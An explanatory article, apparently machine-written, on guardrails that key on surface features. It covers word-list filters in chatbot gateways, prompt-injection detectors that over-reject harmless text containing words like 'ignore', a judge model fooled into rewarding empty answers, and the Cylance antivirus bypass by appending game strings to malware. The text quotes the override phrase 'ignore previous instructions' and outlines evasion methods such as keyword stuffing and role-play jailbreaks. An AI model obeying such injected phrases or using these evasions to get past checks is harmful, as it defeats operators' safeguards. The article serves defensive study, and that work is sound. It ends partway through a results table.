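# Guardrails that check surface features instead of the property they are meant to protect

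## What a guardrail measures and what it is meant to protect

A guardrail is an automatic check that decides whether an input, an output or an action may pass. Companies that run chatbots, for instance, place guardrails around the language model, the program that reads a user's text and writes the reply, to stop it from helping someone build a weapon. Every guardrail is meant to establish some fact, called the protected property, such as that a request is harmless, an answer is correct or a customer is an adult. Software can seldom observe this property directly, so it checks a surface feature, such as a word, a phrase, a format or a position in the text. A surface feature is easy to measure and tends to accompany the property, but it is not the property itself. Problems start when the guardrail bases its decision on the surface feature instead of the property.

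Programmers "kill" a process when they shut down a program that has stopped responding. Someone who asks a chatbot how to do this wants ordinary technical help, but the request contains a word that also appears in threats. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses this example to explain how a guardrail that relies on such words ends up refusing harmless requests. The surface feature here is the word "kill", and the property the guardrail is meant to protect is the harmlessness of the request. Such a guardrail can also miss a request for help with hurting someone if the request uses mild language.

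*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by the stage at which they act: some inspect the prompt before the model receives it, some monitor the model's internal computation, and some inspect the finished reply. A guardrail may be a fixed rule, a statistical classifier or a second language model. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which a guardrail can check too. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models (separate AI models that classify text as safe or harmful) on prompts, reasoning and replies, and found that on average they judged prompts best and reasoning worst. If a model can run code or operate other software, a monitor may inspect each action and stop it.

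A less visible guardrail operates during training. Developers often improve a model by rewarding its good answers, which requires some way to decide which answers are good. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using a second language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the trained model's answer, then returns yes for a reward of 1 or no for a reward of 0. If it wrongly accepts a bad answer, the trained model learns to produce more answers like it.

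The same structure is common outside chatbots. Antivirus programs control which files may run, DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and websites estimate whether a visitor is old enough to enter.

One good reason to measure surface features is that a guard can check them without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, if a language model can produce any finite text, a guard that stops every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A list of banned phrasings meets that condition, but a general policy about whether statements are true, or about what a program will do when run, does not. A word list can therefore enforce its own rule perfectly, even if the rule is the wrong one. Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum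 average error rate, so a check of meaning may be very good without being perfect.

### The two errors and the usual scores

A guardrail makes a wrongful acceptance when it passes something it should have stopped, and a wrongful rejection when it stops something it should have passed. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms for classifiers of harmful prompts. Judging a guardrail requires both error rates, because it could avoid all wrongful acceptances by blocking everything, or all wrongful rejections by passing everything.

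Evaluators therefore report a pair of numbers. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard stops. Precision is the share of stopped items that really are harmful. Wrongful acceptances lower recall and wrongful rejections lower precision. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, which is meant to prevent a guard from scoring well on one alone. A guard can still get a high F1 without distinguishing safe items from unsafe ones. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 731 recorded steps by AI agents, 525 of them unsafe, and scored a rule that flags every step. The rule has perfect recall and a precision of 525/731, or about 0.72, which gives an F1 of 0.836. Its balanced accuracy,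 the average of the share of unsafe items stopped and the share of safe items passed, is 0.500, the score expected from tossing a coin.

F1 can also conceal how a guard performs at the setting its operator needs. Many guards produce a numerical score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item is stopped. A comparison in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly rejected at most 5% of safe items. Two guards with almost identical F1 scores on requests, 88.5% and 88.8%, then caught 46.6% and 78.6% of the harmful ones. (The better guard is the one the paper introduces.)

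The meaning of "false positive" depends on which verdict an author calls positive. In work on filters, positive means "flagged as harmful", so for Wu and colleagues a false positive is safe content that the guard blocks. In work on graders, positive means "accepted as correct", so Zhao and colleagues count a false positive when a judge rewards an answer with no content. Age checks also treat acceptance as positive. *FATE AgeEstimation API v1*, a specification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the false positive rate as the proportion of people of a given age whose estimated age is above the threshold. For 17-year-olds and a threshold of 18, those are minors whom the check lets in. A low false positive rate is therefore good for harmless users in work on filters, but good for safety in work on graders and age checks. The terms "wrongful acceptance"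 and "wrongful rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

### How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong thing

People choose the surface features in a word list, but a classifier learns its own from examples. Developers label texts as harmful or harmless and adjust the classifier until its outputs match the labels. If nearly every harmful example contains an alarming word and hardly any harmless example does, the rule "stop texts with alarming words" matches the labels about as well as "stop harmful texts", and nothing in the data favors the second rule. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface feature because that feature predicted the label in the training data.

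The idea predates chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together scattered findings under the name "shortcut learning" and illustrated them with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures of the same kind can distinguish these rules. Distinguishing them requires out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or style than the training data.

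The real cases they collected have the same form. An image classifier that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise a cow on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its prediction. They also retell an anecdote from animal research about rats that seemed to tell maze walls apart by colour but were actually smelling the paint.

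Why models tend to learn the easier rule is less settled. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says that training can settle on a surface feature when that feature is far more informative about the label than the intent behind the prompt is. Taken literally, this cannot happen where the labels record intent correctly, because nothing then predicts the label better than intent. A surface feature can still predict those labels almost as well, so something else must explain why the model learns it. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) points to simplicity bias, the tendency of the standard training method to pick up simple features first. A word such as "exploit" is a far simpler feature than a person's purpose, and once the simple rule has removed most of the errors on the training examples, there is little pressure to learn a harder one. The paper offers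 this as an intuitive explanation. The underlying theory is unfinished, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### A thousand prompts

Ordinary testing misses the problem. In an invented example, a tester assembles 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A guardrail that only checks for alarming words would classify all but 40 correctly.

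| | Contains alarming words | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 480 | 20 |
| Harmless | 20 | 480 |

A guardrail that only checks for the word stops the 500 prompts in the left column and passes the 500 in the right. It is correct on 480 of each, so its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 96%. It gets the other 40 wrong because they are either harmless prompts that contain the word or harmful prompts that don't.

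A second guard might respond to harm itself but misjudge one prompt in 25, whatever the wording. It would also score about 96% on all four measures, and it would get 38 or 39 of the same 40 prompts right. A buyer who sees only the averages cannot tell the two guards apart. Testing 100,000 prompts in the same proportions would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same 96%.

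The difference matters when the mixture of prompts changes, and attackers can change it because they choose their own words. If all 500 harmful prompts avoided the alarming vocabulary, the matcher's recall would drop from 96% to zero, while the second guard's would not change.

Actual test data can be more lopsided than this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 collections. Several were entirely malicious or entirely benign, and for those, recognising the collection was enough to know the label. On new prompts from familiar collections, one detector reached an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. When Fomin held out each collection in turn and tested the detector on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, so wrong rankings rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. Some of these errors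 may come from kinds of attack that the detector had never met, so the drop is grounds for suspecting a shortcut but does not prove there was one.

### Why meaningless changes are informative

A more direct method is to change something that should not matter, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes as "poke it and see what happens" testing. For example, a program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable should give the same result if the tester replaces "Mexican food" with "Indian food".

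A guard that responds only to the protected property must give the same verdict on any two inputs that are alike in that property. Adding text or data with no bearing on the property does not change that property, so if the verdict changes, the guard was responding at least partly to something else. The tester does not need access to the guard's workings, or even the right answer, because two different verdicts on equivalent inputs cannot both be correct. In the invented example, a tester could add an alarming word to each of the 480 ordinary harmless prompts while keeping them harmless. The matcher would reverse its verdict on all 480, and the second guard would change none of its verdicts.

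An unchanged verdict does not show that a guard ignores surface features. The guard may depend on a feature nobody has tried, or its score may have shifted without crossing the threshold. A changed verdict needs a comparison to show which feature caused it, since any added text might affect the guard. Li and colleagues therefore match each inserted trigger word, a word common in attacks, with a neutral technical term of similar length. If the trigger word raises the rejection rate and the neutral term does not, the word itself is responsible.

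It is harder to judge whether a change really is irrelevant. In one collection that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, a tag marks text from an untrusted outside source. The tag appears in the record of all 352 unsafe steps and of 321 of the 868 safe ones. A guard that uses the tag isn't necessarily taking a shortcut, because the origin of a text is legitimate evidence about the risk. They also distinguish between a cue being present in the data and a guard relying on it. In another collection, attackers' commands were shorter than honest ones, and length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.910. Yet among sessions with commands of similar length, an AI monitor's suspicion scores still separated attacks from honest work far better than length did (0.896 against 0.607), so the monitor was evidently using more than length.

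### Imprecision is a different fault

Some guardrails measure the right property inaccurately. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested six programs that estimate a person's age from a photograph, using about eleven million pictures. On one set of visa photographs, the best program was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Programs like these sometimes wrongly accept a 17-year-old as over 25, with real consequences, but an operator can plan for such errors. Large errors are rarer than small ones, so a shop that must turn away under-18s can set the threshold at 25 and ask everyone who appears younger for other proof of age. Raising the threshold lets fewer minors through and inconveniences more adults. The word matcher can't be adjusted in the same way. Lowering the number of alarming words that triggers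 a stop won't catch a harmful prompt that contains none of them, unless the guard stops everything.

The two faults can occur together. Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on sex, image quality and region of birth, as well as on age itself. The first three do not determine a person's age, but because they affect accuracy, the same safety margin protects some groups of minors better than others.

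## Word lists in chatbot products, and an antivirus program that trusted a video game's text

The simplest guardrail blocks or passes any message that contains a listed string (an exact sequence of characters). Companies still sell such rules in 2026. API7's *Configure Keyword Guardrails* explains how to set one up in AISIX, a gateway between a company's software and a language model. The customer enters a forbidden string, and the gateway rejects every request that contains it before the request reaches the model. The check needs no outside service or second model.

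Vendors define a match differently. In *Denied words*, the manual for one chatbot builder's filter, an entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains guardrail* describes a case-sensitive rule, so an entry for "DROP TABLE", a command that deletes part of a database, misses the same command in lower case. Amazon's cloud service accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. AISIX examines each message separately, so a phrase split across two messages does not match.

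None of these products checks what a message means. In an example from LiteLLM, another gateway, the filter blocks the message "hi blue" because the customer has listed "blue". Cloud APIM's rule blocks "Can you run DROP TABLE users for me?" and would also block a student's question about what DROP TABLE does.

A regular expression can match many variations of a string instead of just one. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* includes an expression that covers six versions of "ignore previous instructions", a phrase common in attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Another expression looks for US Social Security numbers by matching three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens, so it would also match a part number in that format and miss a Social Security number written without hyphens. Cloudera's sample list of blocked phrases contains "act as", which people use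 in role-play attacks but also when they ask whether vinegar can act as a preservative.

Some rules require a string instead of forbidding it. An example filter from Cloud APIM accepts only messages containing both "please" and "thank you". Kong's *Allow and deny* has a more practical configuration, meant to admit common IT questions. A request must include a phrase from an allow list, such as "what is", "how do I" or "install". A deny list contains terms such as "hack", "malware" and "cve" (the label for entries in a public catalogue of software flaws). Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy* explains that the gateway blocks a request that matches both lists. This configuration would therefore admit "what is a good recipe for soup" but block an administrator who asks how to install the fix for a known flaw and cites its CVE number.

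An attacker can satisfy a check for a required string by adding text without changing the rest of the message, whereas getting past a check for a forbidden string requires rewording the request.

A string rule checks the protected property directly when the aim is to keep the string itself out, as when a company doesn't want a secret project name in its prompts. API7's *Choosing a Guardrail Provider* recommends keyword rules for such policies. For attackers who rephrase, API7 offers a separate check that compares the message with examples by meaning, and Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* describes a similar product. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* also suggests running a new rule in monitor mode first, in which the gateway lets everything through but records what it would have blocked. An operator can count wrongful rejections in that record but not wrongful acceptances, because harmful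 requests that contain no listed string never appear in it.

### Keyword stuffing in an export-control chatbot

Checks that compare meaning can also give too much weight to vocabulary. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, studied a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Every answer costs money, and an outsider could use the chatbot as a free general-purpose assistant. The guardrail is meant to refuse unrelated questions before they reach the language model, so the property it protects is relevance. Someone could try to get past it by keyword stuffing, which means adding export-control terms to an unrelated question.

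Rzepka and colleagues dismiss plain keyword lists as too easy to get around and do not test them. Their filters use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They built two filters on top of it:

- A support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary between the numbers for relevant questions and the numbers for unrelated ones.
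- A centroid filter averages the numbers for all the relevant questions and refuses any new question that is not similar enough to that average.

The training data consisted of only 86 questions about export controls, written by an expert, and 86 unrelated ones. For the test, the researchers took 34 more unrelated questions from the same source and 336 from another collection, and put one to five export-control terms in front of each. They drew the terms at random from 6,582 entries in a trade association's booklet. The table shows the share of the 336 questions that each filter correctly refused, for five embedding models.

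| Embedding model | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |
| bert-base-japanese | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| bge-m3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |

Every SVM became much worse as the number of added terms grew. With the last model in the table, the SVM wrongly accepted 6 of the 336 questions after one added term and 163 after five. The centroid filter with the same model wrongly accepted 5 after one term and none after five. The paper recommends this combination as the remedy, but it is slow for a pre-check that is meant to be quick, since the model usually took about ten times as long to run as the smallest one.

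Rzepka and colleagues explain the result by saying that added terms push a question across the SVM's boundary, whereas the centroid filter accepts only questions close to the core of the topic, and stray terms reduce that closeness. This cannot be a general advantage of centroid filters, because with each of the other four embedding models the centroid filter did worse than the SVM on these 336 questions. With one of those models, it let through 91% of the questions that contained five terms. The paper does not establish why the remedy worked with only one embedding model.

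The evidence for it is also incomplete, because the results give refusal rates only for unrelated questions, and a filter that refused everything would score 100%. The researchers set the centroid filter's threshold to maximize accuracy on the balanced training questions, so it is unlikely to refuse everything. But they used all 86 genuine questions in training and had none left to measure wrongful rejections. They also did not add neutral words of similar length as a control, so the figures do not separate the effect of export-control vocabulary from the effect of any extra text. For future work, they propose training the SVM on stuffed questions or using it as a first filter, followed by the centroid check.

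### Harmless code that platform filters blocked

Customers who rent a language model from a large cloud company usually get that company's own filters with it. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025) compared the filters of three such platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It used the same language model on all three platforms, switched on every safety filter and chose the strictest settings. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, which it had picked because they had succeeded against language models before. These are the results for the filters that inspect prompts:

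| | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Code reviews among them | Malicious prompts blocked (of 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| Platform 2 | 6 | 6 | 112 |
| Platform 3 | 131 | 25 | 114 |

Platform 3 stopped only two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but wrongly rejected 125 more harmless ones. Of these, 95 were mathematics questions. The only harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were requests to review ordinary computer code. One blocked prompt contained a Python script that plots a trained model's output in two or three dimensions.

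Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or formats in code set off the filters, perhaps because they resemble an attack. It offers a matching explanation for the malicious prompts that got through. Of the 51 misses that it sorted by type for Platform 1, 42 wrapped the request in role play, and Unit 42 thinks such prompts exploited a reliance on keywords and explicit phrases. (The platform's totals imply 58 misses.)

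Both explanations are inferences from the pattern of errors, and part of that pattern counts against a simple word list. Unit 42 deliberately included harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about the history of the War on Drugs and the meaning of "kill switch" in software. Platforms 1 and 2 must have passed these, since the only harmless prompts they blocked were code reviews. Alarming words are also unlikely to explain why Platform 3 blocked 95 mathematics questions. Platform 3's threshold may simply be low at the strictest setting. Better evidence would come from changing only the variable names in a blocked script and checking whether the filter then passed it, but Unit 42 did not report such a test.

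### The antivirus program and the game

Traditional antivirus products compare files with a list of known malware, which the vendor has to update constantly. Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, sold a product called CylancePROTECT that relied mainly on a neural network instead. This approach was attractive because the network could recognise malware nobody had seen before. In Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said the company trained the network on about a billion good and bad files.

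In July 2019 a small Sydney security company published an analysis of how the product reached its verdicts. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes taking the program apart and following a file through it. The program first extracted thousands of properties from the file, such as its date stamp, the number of its sections and the readable text inside it. It compared these with stored values and turned the results into 7,000 numbers. The network then reduced the 7,000 numbers to 256, then to another 256, and finally to one. If x stands for the 7,000 numbers, A, B and C for tables of learned weights, and f for a function that compresses large values, the calculation was roughly

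score = f(C · f(B · f(A · x)))

The product reported this score on a scale from -1000, for the most malicious files, to +1000, for the most harmless.

Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on strings in the file. The antivirus program looked up each string in a large stored table, and every match adjusted some of the numbers. Strings are a weak sign of what a program does, because a file can contain text that its code never uses. Other properties, such as how a file is divided into sections, are much harder to change without breaking the program.

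Skylight also found a second mechanism that could overrule the network. It had a few dozen entries, each describing a family of programs to accept or reject, and it applied an entry to any file that closely resembled that family. One entry was named after a popular online game. Imitating the game closely enough to qualify for the exception looked impractical because the comparison used thousands of features, but Skylight guessed that the main network might also have learned to favour the game. The researchers added text from the game's program file to malicious files without changing the malicious code.

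Skylight's researchers first tried a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and its score rose from -852 to +999. Skylight then reported success with all ten programs on a published list of May 2019's top malware. In a wider test with 384 malicious files, about 84% passed at first, and the average score rose from about -920 to +630, according to Vice. A stronger version of the same edit raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. The researchers also ran altered files on machines with the product installed, and no other part of the product stopped the files.

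Skylight removed about 99% of the game's text, keeping only the strings that appeared in the network's own table. The files' scores still rose drastically, though the product still detected some of them as malicious. This suggests that the recognised strings caused the increase, since little else was left. Skylight did not report a control insertion of unrelated text, which would have tested whether adding any large block of text might also disturb a file's score.

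### Where the bias may have come from

Cylance may have added the exception for the game because antivirus programs sometimes block legitimate games and customers complain. It may then have retrained the network to classify the game correctly without the exception. If the network learned to do this by treating the game's text as strong evidence of harmlessness, it would also have become more likely to accept malware containing that text.

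Only parts of this chain are established. Skylight saw the exception in the product and measured the effect of the text, but it described the reason for the exception as speculation and introduced the retraining with "perhaps". SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* (2019) was firmer, stating that the exception had caused the network's bias and leaving only the motive open. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that Cylance "were getting false positives for games", but the article gives no evidence for this.

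Permeh gave a more general explanation, which doesn't require special treatment of one game. He told Vice that a network trained on good files learns what they have in common, and "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". If games were common among the harmless training files and rare among the malicious ones, their text would have predicted the label, and ordinary training could have produced the shortcut. Skylight reported in September 2019 that many other games worked just as well, which fits this simpler explanation. Unless those games also had exceptions, the first game's exception cannot have been the whole cause, and it may only have helped the researchers find the flaw.

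### The vendor's fix and what outsiders made of it

Skylight published its finding without warning Cylance first, because it saw the problem as a way around the product rather than a software vulnerability. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) soon confirmed the problem. On 21 July it added that the problem affected one of its anti-malware components "in certain circumstances" and was not a "universal bypass". The company had already corrected the scoring on its own servers and promised to update customers' computers within days.

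SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* (2019) quotes Cylance's description of its fix. The company added controls to detect tampering with a file's features and keep it from affecting the score, changed the network to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that a quick blacklist would be easy to defeat, and that a real repair would mean relying much less on strings, retraining the network and testing it again thoroughly. He had warned Vice that this would be hard without bringing back wrongful rejections. Cylance's measures went well beyond a blacklist, but its statement did not include error rates from before and after the change.

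On 1 August 2019 the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a notice on the case, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*. It gave the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's figure from internal tests as 50%. CERT did not explain the difference, which could come from the choice of files or from how each side applied the edit. Even at the lower rate, an unskilled attacker would need only a few attempts, and CERT concluded that the effort would be low either way.

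CERT expected the update to stop the particular strings that Skylight had used and to make similar ones harder to find, but it wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgement on an analogy with neural networks that recognise faces and road scenes, which researchers had already fooled. CERT said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such manipulation harder. It advised customers to keep other kinds of protection alongside the product.

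Cylance told CERT that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability, but in September Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was safe, but the researchers could not obtain a copy to check.

### Good words in spam

Spammers had used the same kind of trick years earlier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two common types of filter on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. Each filter gives a word a positive weight if it is more typical of spam and a negative weight if it is more typical of legitimate mail, then blocks a message whose total is too high. Adding enough "good" words can therefore offset the words typical of spam. Spammers who could only guess at good words needed 150 or fewer to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Those who could send test messages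 needed 29 words for one filter and only 9 for the other, which was the better of the two at catching ordinary spam. Retraining on altered messages brought both filters back to about their original performance. Lowd and Meek say frequent retraining is the only remedy they know, and it depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words. Permeh told Vice that Cylance retrained its models about every six months.

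## Prompt-injection detectors that react to words such as "ignore"

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker may type the instructions into a chatbot or hide them in a web page or email that the model opens. Many attacks tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so a detector can learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

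One common defense is a small classifier that blocks each incoming text or passes it to the model. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a wrongful rejection at this stage is final, because the model never sees the text. When the model itself refuses a request, by contrast, the user can sometimes rephrase it.

The other defense is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further so that it resists injections by itself. StruQ divides the prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model to prioritize the instruction field. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies, one that resists an injection and one that obeys it, so that it learns to prefer replies that resist.

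### Harmless sentences with suspicious words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often detectors reject harmless text because of trigger words. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks by frequency, did the same for a collection of harmless prompts, and calculated for each word w

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless prompts and R_m its rank in the attacks, with 1 for the most frequent word. A word that ranked 3,000th in harmless prompts and 40th in attacks would have a difference of 2,960. Words with large differences became candidates. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, removed the irrelevant ones, and three people with security expertise rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks. Li and Liu kept the words with an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale.

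GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences around these words, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu had a language model check the sentences for anything resembling an attack and then reviewed them by hand. They also tested each detector on ordinary harmless prompts and on real attacks. The last row of the table shows results for their own detector.

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
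|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 (general guard model) | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o (general language model) | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The four existing open-source injection detectors, in the top rows, all scored below 60% on NotInject. Li and Liu compare these scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, but every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 came close to 100% while missing most of the attacks.

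Trigger words also cannot fully explain the three lowest scores, because PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops rejected about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless prompts too. The effect of trigger words is clearer for ProtectAIv2, which passed 86% of ordinary prompts but only 76% of sentences with one trigger word, 48% with two and 46% with three. Part of this decline may come from the subject matter. Everyday questions make up 58 of the sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

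Newer guard models do much better on the same sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the worst guard, Granite, wrongly rejected 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. These figures don't measure what share of injections each guard catches.

### Training on the words that set off the detector

To fix the problem, Li and Liu first trained a detector in the usual way on public collections of attacks and harmless prompts. They then tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as a unit.) A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged as an attack revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to write about 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data,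 and trained a new detector from scratch.

The share of NotInject sentences that the detector let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training from scratch mattered, because further training the existing detector on the new sentences raised the NotInject score to only 68.1%.

Li and Liu named the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but their own tests show a cost when the number of added sentences changes:

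| Added harmless sentences | NotInject sentences passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 71.1% |

They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the test sets, so the reported scores somewhat favour the method. The same model also wrote the sentences for both the test and the repair, following the same kind of instructions, so a detector could improve by learning what such sentences look like. The token check can find a word that is suspicious on its own, but not a bias towards a phrase or a position in the text.

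*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the same work, published under a new name at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It reports a 30.4% improvement over the best earlier open-source detector, compared with 30.8% in the preprint. These are relative gains. In the preprint, average accuracy rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points.

### How the repair fares on other text

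*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on prompts for six kinds of assistant, covering shopping, Covid, films, stocks, travel and Python programming. Its attacks begin with an ordinary question for the assistant and avoid the usual trigger words, while its harmless prompts contain trigger words from NotInject. Depending on the subject, ProtectAIv2 missed 15% to 31% of the attacks and wrongly rejected 27% to 82% of the harmless prompts. GPT-4o did better, missing 7% to 16% and wrongly rejecting 3% to 13%, although it had also generated the test data.

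In five of the six subjects, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and rejected at least 98% of the harmless prompts. Reversing its verdicts there would give an almost perfect detector. Fmops missed every attack and rejected nothing, whereas in Li and Liu's tests it caught 93.5% of attacks and rejected most harmless text. Swapped labels in the evaluation could explain the Fmops result and InjecGuard's results in those five subjects, but not InjecGuard's result in Python, where it missed 36% of attacks and rejected under 1% of harmless prompts. Kholkar and Ahuja do not discuss the pattern, and without an explanation it is weak evidence that the repair failed.

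They also trained their own detectors, one each for Python, films and stocks, on examples produced the same way as the test prompts. These missed at most 0.15% of attacks and wrongly rejected at most about 2% of harmless prompts. On NotInject, however, their detector scored 79.0%, below InjecGuard's 87.3%, and on a separate collection of attacks it caught 54.8%, while InjecGuard caught 68.3%.

Shire and Kim provide better evidence on whether such repairs carry over to other prompts. They trained a detector based on DeBERTa, the small language model that also underlies InjecGuard, and it reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data. When given harmless prompts about security and how AI systems work, however, it rejected 31% of 872 from public collections and 48% of 600 that the researchers had written. Adding harmless training examples that resemble attacks almost eliminated wrongful rejections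 of the researchers' prompts, but most of those of the public prompts remained. Adding more of these examples did not close the gap. Shire and Kim did not test whether examples resembling the public prompts would.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. Across five training runs, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while rejecting at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest rejection rate that kept F1 at that level averaged 22.6%. In one run, 32% of all the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9 out of 1 as attacks, so most of the errors were far from the boundary. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the rates do not predict how often a detector would reject ordinary customers' prompts.

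The detector also reacted to surface features other than vocabulary. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the same set and put them into a data format, surrounded them with other text, or added an opening that resembled a system instruction. The detector rejected 81% of the altered prompts, compared with 38% of the whole original set.

### Position, trigger words and topic

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026 and published at ACL in July, extends the question to fine-tuned models. (Its lead author is not the Li of Li and Liu.) The paper gives the following condition for a shortcut:

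I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here x is a prompt, z its label, and φ(x) a surface feature such as a word or a position. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that the surface feature reveals far more about the label than the intent does. Li and colleagues do not calculate either side. They test for three biases that they expect to follow:

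- Position bias means that a model is more likely to reject harmless text because it comes later in the prompt.
- Trigger-word bias means that adding a trigger word raises the chance of rejection, whatever the word's role in the sentence.
- Topic bias means that a model does worse on harmless prompts about subjects missing from its defense training.

For position, they put two unrelated harmless questions into one prompt and scored each answer separately. The models were Llama-3 and Mistral, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without StruQ or SecAlign. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

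| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
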